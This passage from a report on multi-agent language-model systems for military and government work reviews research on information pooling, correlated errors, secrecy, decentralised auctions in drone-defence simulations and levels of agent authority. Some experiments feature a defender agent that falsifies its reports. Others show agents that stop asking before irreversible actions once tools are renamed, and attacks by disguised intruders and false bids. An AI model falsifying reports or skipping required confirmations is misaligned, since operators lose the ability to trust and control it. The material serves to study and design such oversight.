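Social psychologists call a problem like that of sites X and Y a hidden profile, and have used such problems since the 1980s to study why committees overlook what single members know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turns the method into HiddenBench, a test for language-model agents. It has 65 tasks, most for four agents. The researchers wrote three of the tasks, took five from studies of people, and used GPT-4.1 to generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 was right at least 80 per cent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 per cent of the time when given only the shared facts and one agent's private ones.

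In one task, agents play village leaders choosing an evacuation route. They all know that a western city has hotels ready and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a northern hill. Only one agent knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, and a different agent is the only one who knows that the river level is already just below the bridge to the city. The agents vote, discuss and vote again, without being told that their information differs.

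Across 15 models from four families, agents with divided information chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with complete information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent in groups and 98.1 per cent alone with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its score with complete information reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

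Li and colleagues then varied the discussion, mostly with GPT-4.1. The table gives the share of agents that chose correctly. Results on the three tasks are not comparable with those on the 18, because ordinary discussion went much worse on the larger set.

| Condition (GPT-4.1) | Tasks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of 5 rounds | 3 | 10.8% |
| Discussion of 10 rounds | 3 | 20.0% |
| Discussion of 15 rounds | 3 | 23.3% |
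| Discussion of 20 rounds | 3 | 13.3% |
| Prompt to cooperate | 3 | 20.0% |
| Prompt explaining that agents hold different facts | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt to share all information | 3 | 46.7% |
| All facts given to each agent, no discussion | 3 | 73.3% |
| Ordinary discussion | 18 | 3.7% |
| Extra agent that summarises each round | 18 | 24.1% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and objections | 18 | 80.0% |
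| Forced disclosure of all facts in the first round | 18 | 92.6% |

Longer discussion helped up to 15 rounds. Accuracy dropped at 20, but this may be chance, given the few tasks and wide margins of error. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. This may be partly because the instructions for generating tasks made every private fact necessary, so larger groups had more facts to share. If each fact has an 80 per cent chance of being shared, all of them are shared 51 per cent of the time with three agents and 21 per cent with seven. Measured accuracy fell more steeply, from 51 to 2 per cent, though each group size above four was tested on only five new tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

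Li and colleagues conclude that the agents reason well enough about the facts they have, but fail to bring out what only one of them knows. They agree early on the option that the shared facts favour, and seldom ask what others might have left out. The forced-disclosure result is the best evidence for this, since only the disclosure changed, not the models. Appointing one agent to argue against the group is a less dependable remedy. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 23 to 49 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent.

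People have the same difficulty. Across 24 groups of four, those with divided information scored 38.5 per cent on the three original tasks after a 15-minute chat, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored higher than people when it had complete information, but lower when the information was divided. An agency therefore can't assume that replacing a committee with agents removes the problem.

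HiddenBench tests groups of agents only on cases where the facts they all share are misleading, which is the situation an opponent who uses deception tries to create. The 30.1 per cent figure is therefore not the success rate of agent groups in ordinary work, where shared facts probably point the right way in most cases. The prompt also limited agents to one or two sentences per message, which left little room for listing facts.

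The simplest remedy is the two-round exchange. Each agent states one or two facts that matter to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong, then sums up the evidence and votes. It brought three models to between 73 and 80 per cent. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include a researcher at the US Army Cyber Institute, adds a program that steers the discussion. The program tracks each agent's stated beliefs, chooses which agent speaks next and asks that agent for new evidence or a challenge. Across 12 models, the best version averaged 83 per cent on HiddenBench tasks, against 26 per cent for fixed turn-taking. However, the program reads every message, so it is a central component, and losing it would stop the steering. It also tries out the possible next steps before choosing one, which multiplies the number of model calls.

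A group of agents can answer correctly without having pooled its facts. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster-response information among agents, then scored both the group's answer and the shared picture it had built. Even when every fact was reliable, dividing the facts made the shared picture about 34 per cent worse than with complete information, but made answers only 7 to 12 per cent worse. Often the question did not depend on the missing parts. In the port example, a group might correctly name tonight's undeclared ship but have a wrong record of where another ship is moored, and the error would go unnoticed until someone asked about that ship.

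### Small models on narrow tasks

Dividing the work and the information also makes it possible to use smaller models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. It argues that agents use a narrow slice of what a large model can do, because they repeat similar steps, call the same tools and have to produce one strict format. Developers can train a small model for this in a few hours on a graphics processor, and running a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one of 70 to 175 billion. For a drone or a closed network, running locally may matter more than the price, because the agent needs no link to an outside data centre. *Exstill* (2026) cites the paper's estimate, based on case studies rather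 than measured replacement, that small models could take over 40 to 70 per cent of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks.

Later tests support the argument for single steps and weaken it for long chains. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared 16 open models, from 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, with GPT-5 on 30 tasks in an artificial environment. On tasks that needed one tool call, the best open model overall, with 26 billion parameters, passed every run and GPT-5 passed 98 per cent. A model with 3 billion parameters reliably scored above 80 per cent. When a second call depended on the first, the 26-billion-parameter model passed 73 per cent of runs and GPT-5 passed 82 per cent. On tasks that combined several partly conflicting sources, they scored 40 and 42 per cent. On long planning tasks with fixed constraints, the open model passed no runs and GPT-5 passed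 one in ten. Stronger large models have appeared since GPT-5, so the gap on the harder tasks is probably wider now.

These results suggest a division of labour for the four analysts. A small model can look up a ship in a register or pull dates from a report. Small models score poorly on tasks like weighing seven facts about two sites, so the agent that merges the findings may need a larger one. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that favours small models as the default, also reserves large models for safety-critical judgements, which are common in military work.

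The larger worry for armed forces is how a specialised model behaves outside its training data. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters on simulated office tasks. Its success rate rose from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, but only from 52 to 81 per cent on unfamiliar ones with distracting tools added. The training also taught the model to ask before taking an irreversible step, such as deleting an event or sending a message. The model lost much of this habit when given new tools, because it had tied the habit to the old tools' names. A logistics agent that always asks before cancelling an order might therefore stop asking after a software update renames the command.

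*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) reports that a model of 1.7 billion parameters, strong on the planning domains it trained on, produced no valid plan in 500 attempts across two new domains. The paper cautions that this result comes from one model and two domains. The plans had correct syntax and mostly legal steps, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal, so a test program that checks only the format would have passed them. Training by trial and reward doesn't remove the problem. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained this way and agents trained on examples both got worse, to varying degrees, when requests, tools or surroundings changed. One symptom to look for in traces is an agent contradicting its own earlier record. In a shopping test reported in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026),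 such contradictions rose from 4 to 22 per cent of errors in unfamiliar surroundings.

### When agents fail together

Buyers often hope that several agents will correct one another by voting. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

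If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If they always err on the same questions, the vote is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent. This is a common-cause failure, in which several agents fail together because they share a model, a data source or a supplier.

Most groups will fall somewhere in between. Suppose each agent is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but on one question in ten something misleads all five, and their remaining errors are independent. The majority vote is then right 89 per cent of the time. Adding more agents of the same kind cannot raise this above 90 per cent, because they would be misled on the same tenth of questions.

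| Five agents, each right 80% of the time | Errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| Answer is right when all five agree | 99.9% | 83% | 80% |
| Questions in 1,000 on which two given agents are both wrong | 40 | 111 | 200 |

People are most likely to be misled when all the agents agree. A commander who sees five agents give the same answer might feel almost certain, and would be justified if their errors were independent. But if half of the errors are shared, a unanimous answer is wrong one time in six. A tester can use the bottom row to find out which case applies, by running two agents separately on 1,000 old questions with known answers and counting how often both are wrong. A count far above 40 means that they share a weakness.

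Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the version caused by similar models "monoculture collapse". A drone simulation by Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, shows what it could look like. Within each team, every defending drone ran the same model and received a picture of each contact. When the intruders looked like birds, the stronger of two models left them out of the pursuit in about 60 per cent of decisions, against 1 to 16 per cent without the disguise. The cheaper model also mistook them for birds. A second drone with the same model is a poor check on the first, since it is likely to make the same mistake. A one-sentence warning in the prompt cut the figure to between 0 and 25 per cent, but someone had to know about the disguise beforehand. The pictures were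 reference images, not views from a moving camera, so the percentages are weak evidence of how real drones would perform.

Agents that run on different models can still make the same error if they all read the same forged shipping register. Agents with separate sources may err separately even if they share one model, which is another reason to divide information among them. Discussion can also lead agents to share errors. Reid and colleagues list conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors, as a separate way for groups to fail. If the agents record their answers before they talk, a supervisor can see how much they already agreed. It is better to measure shared errors before deciding whether to mix suppliers, since a second supplier's model may have the same weakness.

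Voting can't replace pooling facts, however. In the example of sites X and Y, four agents that reason perfectly still vote for the wrong site because each lacks the private facts the other three hold. Likewise, in the tests by Kim and colleagues, agents that never communicated amplified errors the most.

### Pooling facts without spreading them

HiddenBench rewards agents for telling each other everything, but need-to-know rules forbid much of that sharing. In the launcher example, the heat image may come from a satellite whose abilities are secret, and the intercepted call from a source who would be in danger if the opponent learned of the interception. An agent that posts both facts to the whole group solves the analytical problem but risks exposing the satellite's abilities and the source. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it,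 and a message between agents is irreversible for the same reason.

An agent can also leak information without passing on a file. If the agent with the intercept asks the satellite agent to photograph berth 6 at two in the morning, the satellite agent learns that somebody expected something there. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, with a tight limit on message length, asking first gave 100 right answers out of 100, against 74 when the other agent sent as much of its table as would fit. However, asking shows the table's holder what the asker is interested in. Sending the whole table would avoid that but expose everything in it. Reporting only a probability also leaks some information. An agent that knows the three shared facts expects 89 per cent for X from them alone, so if a colleague reports 80 per cent, the agent can infer that the colleague has evidence pointing to Y.

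Small risks accumulate over many messages, as they do over a chain of hand-offs. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of containing something the receiver should not have, the chance of at least one leak in 40 messages is 33 per cent. A shared log makes leaks more harmful, because whoever reads it receives every earlier leak at once.

Telling an agent to keep secrets is a weak safeguard. When Li and colleagues told agents to share everything, the agents still withheld enough to fail more than half the time. Prompts evidently give loose control over what agents disclose, and there is little reason to expect tighter control when the prompt tells them to withhold. Permissions that deny an agent access to a file are a stronger safeguard. Between compartments, a fixed program can let through only certain fields, such as a place, a time and a probability, and block free text. The program cannot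 judge whether the place itself reveals the source, so a person still has to decide which fields are safe.

Where the rules allow it, one agent with clearance for all four private facts can combine them and give the others only the conclusion, "site Y, 67 per cent". This achieves the good result of pooling, but it puts all the facts on one machine, which dividing them was meant to avoid. A coalition may have no such agent, because no ally will let another's system read its sources. If each fact counts as evidence on its own, the allies can exchange corrected probabilities instead. If the facts matter only in combination, the allies must either share a version with the source removed or accept that the group will sometimes miss the answer.

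The published tests help with only half of this choice, because HiddenBench, *Consilience* and Chu and Shen's experiments score correct answers but do not penalise leaked secrets. An agency can measure both accuracy and leaks on invented cases that resemble its own. It would run one agent with all the facts, the divided group under its real access rules, and the same group with a structured exchange of permitted facts. Suppose they solve 80, 30 and 70 cases out of 100. The divided group then solves 50 fewer cases than the single agent, about 10 because of secrecy and the other 40 because its agents did not exchange what they were allowed to. The agency can also plant a marked fact in each compartment and search the messages for it, which shows how many of the 40 recovered cases involved a leak.

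## Coordinating agents when no one is in charge

Once each agent has its files and sensors, the group must still decide which agent does which task. Without a central coordinator, the agents can discuss this in free text or follow a fixed procedure that turns their preferences into an assignment. The mapping drones described earlier used a simple procedure of this kind when the nearer drone took a disputed strip. An auction extends that rule to many agents and many tasks.

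### An auction without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, proposed the consensus-based auction algorithm for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Each agent keeps its own table, which lists the highest bid it has heard of for every task and the agent that made it. The agents then go through five steps:

1. Each agent scores every task by how well it could do it, for example by how soon it could get there.
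2. An agent without a task bids its score on the best task for which it can beat the bid in its table.
3. Agents send their tables to the neighbours they can reach and keep the higher bid for each task.
4. An agent that finds a higher bid on its own task gives way. A fixed rule, such as the lower number winning, settles ties.
5. The agents repeat the process until their tables stop changing.

Suppose defenders A, B and C face intruders 1, 2 and 3 and score them as follows.

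| | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 | Intruder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Defender B | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Defender C | 4 | 7 | 6 |

In the first round, A bids 9 for intruder 1, B bids 8 for the same intruder and C bids 7 for intruder 2. When they exchange tables, B sees A's higher bid and withdraws its own. B's next-best score is 5 for intruder 2, but C's bid of 7 beats that, so B takes intruder 3 with a bid of 3. A is therefore assigned to intruder 1, B to intruder 3 and C to intruder 2, for a total score of 9 + 3 + 7 = 19.

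The best assignment is A2, B1 and C3, worth 8 + 8 + 6 = 22. To reach it, A and C would each have to accept a task worth one point less to them, so that B could gain five. The auction misses this assignment because an agent never gives up a task on which it holds the highest bid.

The auction achieves at least 50 per cent of the best possible total, according to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024), because it gives the same result as some central programs that repeatedly pick the highest remaining score. Each pick rules out at most two pairs from the best assignment, one with the same agent and one with the same task. Neither can score higher than the pick, or the program would have chosen it first. The best total is therefore at most twice the auction's. In the example the auction reaches 86 per cent of the best total, but if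 A scores two tasks at 10 and 9 while B scores them at 9 and 0, it gets 10 out of a possible 18.

Choi and colleagues prove that the agents reach an assignment without conflicts "under reasonable assumptions on the scoring scheme". In their second algorithm, where each agent can collect a bundle of tasks, the main assumption is that holding one task never makes another more valuable. That assumption fails if a drone's picture of a bridge is useful only with a picture of the road leading to it. Bids also need time to spread. In a line of four drones that each hear only their neighbours, a bid takes three exchanges to travel from one end to the other, and the scores should not change much in the meantime. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, by Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, extends the method to agents that don't exchange messages in synchronised rounds.

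The agents compare only bids, so they do not need to agree about the situation. This is an advantage over a design in which every agent works out the best assignment for the whole group and then does its own part. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that such agents can choose conflicting tasks if their information differs. Suppose B scores intruder 1 at 8, but A has B's score as 5. A then calculates that it should take intruder 1 and B should take intruder 2, while B calculates the opposite. Both fly to intruder 1, and no one covers intruder 2.

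An auction fails in a similar way when agents cannot exchange bids. If B's radio fails before the first exchange, A still takes intruder 1 and C takes intruder 2. But B never receives A's bid of 9, so A and B both chase intruder 1 and no one covers intruder 3. If the link returns, B leaves intruder 1 to A, but by then it may be too far from intruder 3 to catch it.

Later versions address other weaknesses. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) has agents bid on clusters of nearby tasks, because bids on single tasks ignore how well the tasks fit into one route. Its median result was 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the best assignment than the bundle algorithm's. The survey also describes an extension that handles tasks needing more than one agent, which the basic auction cannot do.

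Analyst agents could bid for ports or documents in the same way. But an auction only assigns the work and doesn't pool what the agents find. In the launcher example, four agents could therefore divide their reading perfectly and still all vote for site X.

### The perimeter-defence experiment

Ullah and colleagues tested how well an auction among language-model agents works against an opponent. They used the same simulation that produced the earlier results on disguised intruders. Four defenders try to keep two or four intruders, also run by language models, out of a region for 40 seconds. If one unit of distance stands for 10 metres, the arena is a kilometre across and each defender sees 350 metres ahead. A defender that intercepts an intruder is lost along with it. Once a second, the models choose tasks such as chasing an intruder, guarding a station or scouting, while conventional control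 software flies the drones.

The researchers compared three designs. In the commander team, one defender's model assigns each defender a task. If that defender is lost, another takes over. In the auction team, each defender calculates bids from a formula, its model adjusts them, and an auction settles conflicts. The independent team uses the same bids without the auction, so each defender takes its own top-ranked task.

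Each team played under five network conditions, with each of the two numbers of intruders and 30 starting positions, for a total of 900 episodes across all teams. All agents ran on a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows how often at least one intruder got through, out of 60 episodes for each team under each network condition.

| Network condition | Commander | Auction | Independent |
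|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: every message arrives | 15 | 9 | 14 |
| Independent loss: 30% of exchanges fail at random | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| Burst loss: same average, but failures come in runs | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Short radio range, with teammates relaying messages | 26 | 8 | 21 |
| One defender falsifies its reports | 22 | 12 | 16 |

In the four conditions without falsified reports, intruders got through in 15 per cent of episodes against the auction team, 32 per cent against the commander team and 29 per cent against the independent team. The difference between the commander and auction teams is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval: 9 to 24 percentage points). Removing the commander made little difference by itself, since the independent team did about as badly as the commander team.

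The auction's advantage came from the episodes with four intruders, where intruders beat the auction team in 28 of 120 episodes, the commander team in 64 and the independent team in 65. With only two intruders, they beat the auction team 8 times, the commander team 12 times and the independent team 4 times. The independent team therefore did slightly better than the auction team, though the difference could be chance. When there are only two intruders to stop, it matters less if some of the four defenders chase the same one.

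The simulation checked once a second whether two defenders had the same task. On the ideal network, they did in 68 per cent of checks for the independent team and in none of 2,035 checks for the auction team. Across the four conditions, a known intruder had no pursuer 42 per cent of the time with the independent team and 13 per cent of the time with the auction team.

The commander divided the known intruders almost as well, leaving them without a pursuer for 14 per cent of the time, but it was worse at finding new ones. Only 16 of the 39,077 tasks it assigned were scouting tasks, and intruders went unseen for 59 per cent of their time, compared with 41 per cent against the auction team. The decentralised teams scouted because the researchers' bid formula gave scouting a value, whereas the commander's model had no such formula. This difference weakens the experiment as evidence against central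 control. The experiment did not test a central program that used the same bids to calculate the best assignment, which would have been harder to beat.

A better model also closed much of the gap. With GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders got through in 8 of 60 episodes on the ideal network and 4 of 60 with falsified reports, matching or beating the auction team with the cheap model. When both teams used the stronger model on the ideal network with four intruders, the commander team failed in 8 of 30 episodes and the auction team in 7. A stronger model cannot help a defender that never receives the commander's orders, and the researchers did not test the stronger commander with message loss or a short radio range.

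### Lost messages, short range and a lying member

Random message loss changed each team's breach rate, the share of episodes in which an intruder got through, by at most 2 percentage points. Defenders repeat their messages ten times a second, so at a 30 per cent loss rate the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million. Burst loss, which removes several repeats in a row, raised the commander team's breach rate by 10 points and the independent team's by 8, but left the auction team's unchanged. The intervals are wide, with the commander team's running from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 26.

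A short radio range did the most damage. It raised the commander team's breach rate by 18 points, with an interval from 1 to 36, while the auction team's fell by 2. Yet the auction team had the worse network: all its surviving defenders could reach one another, directly or by relay, in only 14 per cent of communication rounds, compared with 61 per cent for the commander team. The commander team probably suffered more because its commander must receive reports and send orders, and only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. A cut-off defender in the auction team still acts on its own bids. Duplicated tasks reappeared in 27 per cent of checks, as in the example where B loses its link, but they did not lead to more breaches in these episodes.

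In the last condition, one defender reported an intruder 10 units (100 metres on the same scale) away from its true position. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes. The breach rate rose by 12 points for the commander team, 5 for the auction team and 3 for the independent team, but all three intervals include zero. The test was also lenient on both main designs, because the liar was never the commander and did not falsify any bids. In the example, if B falsely bid 99 for intruder 1, A would leave that intruder to B even if B then flew elsewhere. The auction has no defence against false bids like this.

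### How much say the model should have

In the main experiment, the auction team's models had little control over their bids. They could choose one of four sets of weights, rate each intruder as low, medium or high priority, and name up to three preferred tasks. The formula values pursuing a known intruder at 1.2 plus the product of priority, urgency and the chance of catching it. If urgency times the chance of capture is 0.8, the pursuit is worth 2.0 at medium priority, which counts as 1, and 1.6 at low priority, which counts as 0.5. Guarding a station is worth at most 0.55 under the standard weights, so a model can lower the value of a pursuit by rating the intruder as low priority, but the pursuit will still be worth more than guarding.

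Ullah and colleagues then let the models set all 12 weights of the formula and multiply the total value of a pursuit by any number from 0 to 2. With the cheap model, the breach rate across the four conditions rose from 15 to 53 per cent, an increase of 38 percentage points (interval 30 to 45). After spotting an intruder, the model typically put so much weight on the threat that guarding and scouting lost their value, and more intruders went unseen.

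The stronger model did much better with the same freedom. On the ideal network with four intruders, its team failed in 7 of 30 episodes, compared with 23 of 30 for the cheap model. But the cheap model also failed in 7 of 30 when it had little control, so in this setting the extra freedom and the more expensive model together added no measurable protection.

More control did help when harmless objects shared the sky. The researchers added a bird and two civilian drones to five episodes and gave the models a picture of each contact. The stronger model with wide control ignored nearly all the harmless contacts, destroyed all 20 intruders and lost no defender to a harmless object. The cheap model with little control lost 4 of its 20 defenders to civilian drones. It usually failed to recognise these drones, and could only lower the priority of those it did recognise. A buyer who restricts a model's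 control should therefore still give it an explicit way to ignore a contact.

The disguise undid this advantage. The researchers used four pictures of drones built from stuffed birds, and two of the pictures showed the "bird" in a person's hand. The stronger model's auction team destroyed 4 of 20 intruders, down from 20, and its commander team destroyed 2, down from 14. With the one-sentence warning, each team destroyed 14. The warning did not help with the cheap model. Its auction team still destroyed only 4 intruders, and its losses to harmless objects rose from 5 defenders to 11. These figures come from five episodes per team, but they suggest that neither arrangement protects a group whose members all misread the same picture, because an auction only shares out the contacts that the agents consider worth chasing.

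### Limits of the simulation

The simulation paused while a model was answering. The cheap model took a median of 2.0 seconds to answer, and the stronger one took 5.7. Over 40 seconds of real flight, a defender waiting for each answer from the stronger model would make about 7 decisions instead of 40, and an intruder flying at 20 metres a second would cover 114 metres during each wait. These delays could shrink or eliminate the advantage of a better model.

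Sensing was noise-free, so each defender knew the exact position of every intruder in its field of view. It also always knew where its teammates were, even without a radio link, which helps a cut-off defender choose a sensible task. Real drones would lose some of that knowledge when they lost the link, which is when the auction's independence from the network should help. The drones moved in two dimensions with no wind, and the researchers designed the bid formula for this game.

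The 40-second limit also hides some failures. Of the 254 four-intruder episodes without a breach, 126 ended with an intruder still flying, and most of those intruders were still closing in. The breach rates are useful for comparing teams in this game, but they don't predict how often a real defence would fail.

### Robots that talk it over

Other studies have found that decentralised groups do worst. In the clearest, *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023) compared four ways for language models to plan the moves of simulated warehouse robots. In the decentralised version, each robot had its own model, and the models took turns commenting until one announced a final plan. In the central version, a single model planned for every robot. In the first of two hybrids, a central model proposed a plan and the robots' models then discussed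 it. In the second, the central model kept control of the plan, but each robot's model checked its own part and could object.

The table shows the share of 40 runs in which the robots completed the task. Groups had 4 to 32 robots in the first two tasks and 4 to 10 in the others.

| Task | Decentralised discussion | Central plan, then discussion | Central planner | Central planner with objections |
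|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes | 25% | 52.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Moving boxes, collisions possible | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 57.5% |
| Warehouse with mobile robots | 0% | 5% | 15% | 62.5% |
| Lifting boxes together | 52.5% | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |

The decentralised models often repeated what others had said or kept proposing the same action. In the lifting task, their successful runs used 50 times as many tokens as the central planner's. A central planner working alone did worse as the number of robots grew, while objections from the robots' models caught errors such as two robots heading for the same spot.

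The best hybrid performed worse when its prompt included the old dialogue. In the harder box task, it completed 57.5 per cent of runs with only a record of past positions and actions, but 32.5 per cent when the full dialogue was added. A group should therefore keep a short record of its members' actions and leave out most of their dialogue.

The models were June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and a run counted as a failure if the discussion exceeded the length the model could handle or a set number of rounds. Newer models can read far more text, so they may avoid some of those failures. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) also reports that, across the systems it surveys, central planners get worse as robots are added and purely decentralised ones often underperform. It cites the box-moving results of Chen and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent.

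### Agents that pass work on

Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentNet*, report a better result for decentralised agents. In their system, an agent that receives a task can do it, pass it on unchanged, or split it, keeping the part it is good at and passing on the rest. Each agent stores examples of earlier work. The system strengthens links between agents that succeed together and removes weak links. It also records which agents have already handled a task, to stop the task from looping between them.

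AgentNet answered 94, 86 and 92 per cent of a set of logic questions correctly when run with three different models. MetaGPT, which has fixed roles and a set order of work, scored 64, 53 and 51 per cent. The best rival group design scored 90, 86 and 75 per cent. On mathematics, AgentNet and the best rival were within a percentage point of each other. The tests had only 100 to 140 questions, so small gaps mean little.

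These results are weaker evidence for decentralisation than they appear. Without the learning phase, AgentNet's score on the logic questions fell from 86 to 76 per cent with one of the models. Much of its success therefore came from stored experience, which a central system could also use. The first step is also partly central, because the system compares all the agents' abilities and chooses one to receive the task. Yang and colleagues claim that the system tolerates faults, but their robustness test varied the number of agents and the size of their memories, and included no opponents or failing links.

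Passing a task along can also take several hand-offs. In one example, three agents in turn forwarded a simple grammar question before the fourth started work on it.

### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues gave every model full knowledge of the surroundings and a perfect connection. That removed the main reasons for decentralising, since no robot knew anything the central planner didn't and every order arrived. In the perimeter game, each defender saw only part of the arena, and under some conditions the defenders couldn't reach one another. These conditions explain part of the difference in results, but even on the ideal network, the auction team allowed fewer breaches than the commander team with the same model.

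An intruder can make a plan out of date by turning, whereas a plan for moving boxes stays valid until a robot acts. The auction team held a new auction every second. A group that needs many rounds of discussion for each decision would struggle to match that pace, although neither simulation penalised the agents for time spent thinking.

Of the differences that might explain the reversal, the fixed procedure has the best support. Ullah and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the auction, against the same opponents and under the same network conditions, and the auction cut the breach rate by 14 percentage points (interval 6 to 22). The agents never had to persuade one another. AgentNet likewise limits each agent to three choices and blocks loops, and in the best hybrid by Chen and colleagues, a central model makes the final decision on the plan. Unlike free discussion, all three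 designs limit how long the models can negotiate. However, no one has tried the auction on the warehouse tasks or free discussion in the perimeter game, so it is not yet known how much of the reversal comes from the procedure. Kim and colleagues, whose decentralised groups debated in rounds, also found that the value of coordination depended on the task.

### Choosing an arrangement and spotting failure

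The table is a starting point for a trial. The evidence behind it comes from simulations and question sets, and each row applies only if a single agent cannot do the job equally well.

| Situation | Arrangement to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable links, and tasks that depend on one another | Central planner, with each agent checking its own part | Stops if the planner or its links fail |
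| Unreliable links, and separate tasks that a formula can score | Auction | Duplicated and uncovered tasks while links are down |
| Many more agents than tasks, with little harm from duplication | Independent agents | Breaks down as tasks increase |
| Mixed requests for specialists on a reliable network | Agents that pass work on | Long chains of hand-offs |

Free discussion is not in the table because it did badly at assigning work. Discussion may still help agents weigh evidence if they exchange facts in a structured way.

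A force could also use a central planner while communication links hold and switch to an auction when they fail. The studies here did not test that switch. If agents A and C still follow the planner's last orders after B has started bidding, the group can duplicate tasks even though the planner and the auction are both working correctly.

Duplicated tasks are the easiest failure to measure. A supervisor can check the traces at regular intervals and count how often two agents hold the same task. An auction with good communication links should produce almost no duplicates, so a sudden rise suggests that bids are not getting through. Tasks that need two agents have to be marked beforehand, or the count will include them.

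A task can go uncovered because no agent takes it on or because no agent knows it exists. The traces show the first kind, such as a known intruder that no one is pursuing or a port on the list that no agent has opened, but they do not show an intruder that no agent has seen. The commander team in the perimeter game would have looked well organised to anyone who checked only its assignments. To find tasks that the agents never detected, a tester needs an independent record of what was there, and should also check how much time the agents spend searching.

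Agents are stuck in endless renegotiation when the same task keeps changing hands, or when they keep exchanging messages that contain no new fact or proposal. A limit on rounds, followed by a fixed rule such as "the lower number wins", ends the negotiation. In an auction, a small penalty for switching tasks also helps. If agents A and B both score an intruder at about 5.0 and their scores vary by 0.1 from second to second, the pursuit may pass back and forth until the intruder gets through. With a penalty of 0.3 for taking over, B leaves A to finish the chase, though A sometimes keeps a task that B could now do slightly better.

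## Setting what agents may do without asking

An auction can determine which agent takes a task, but not whether that agent needs a person's approval to carry it out. Whoever sets up the group therefore has to define each agent's authority.

### Four levels of authority

The responsible office first lists every action that the agents' tools and permissions allow, including actions it does not expect them to take. It then rates each one by the harm it would do if the agent were wrong, and by how quickly and completely someone could reverse it. With those ratings it assigns the action to one of four levels:

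- Act alone: the agent acts and records what it did.
- Act unless stopped: the agent announces the action, and a person can cancel or reverse it.
- Ask first: the agent waits until a person approves.
- Never: the agent has no means of taking the action, and its operator cannot grant permission.

An agent told to "act unless stopped" goes ahead when nobody answers, while one told to "ask first" does not. "Act unless stopped" therefore suits only actions that a person can still undo after noticing them. If an agent announces that it is wiping a disk and finishes two seconds later, it is in practice acting alone, because a person has almost no time to stop it and cannot easily reverse the result.

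For a group of agents that defends a military network, the result might look like this.

| Action | Harm if the agent is wrong | Reversal | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs on its own network | Slight, if the agent cannot pass them on | Nothing to reverse | Act alone |
| Isolate a laptop from the network | One person stops working | Minutes | Act unless stopped |
| Shut down a server | Hundreds of people lose a service, and evidence in the server's memory disappears | Hours for the service, impossible for the evidence | Ask first |
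| Act on an outsider's machine | Damage to a hospital or a neutral state whose computer the attacker has taken over | Often impossible | Never |

Small harms add up when agents act often. The detector in the earlier cyber-defence example raised about 1,000 false alerts a day. If the agents isolated a laptop each time and reconnecting it took ten minutes, staff would lose about 167 working hours a day. The table therefore also needs a limit on how many actions agents may take. This limit has to cover the whole group, because ten agents that may each isolate 20 laptops an hour can together isolate 200 an hour.

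Asking first also has a cost, because an intruder can spread while the agent waits. Suppose a mistaken server shutdown costs 1,200 hours of users' work, and a wait for approval costs 6,000 hours when the intrusion is real. If p is the chance that an alert is real, and the person who checks it always decides correctly, shutting down without asking is better when

p × 6,000 > (1 − p) × 1,200

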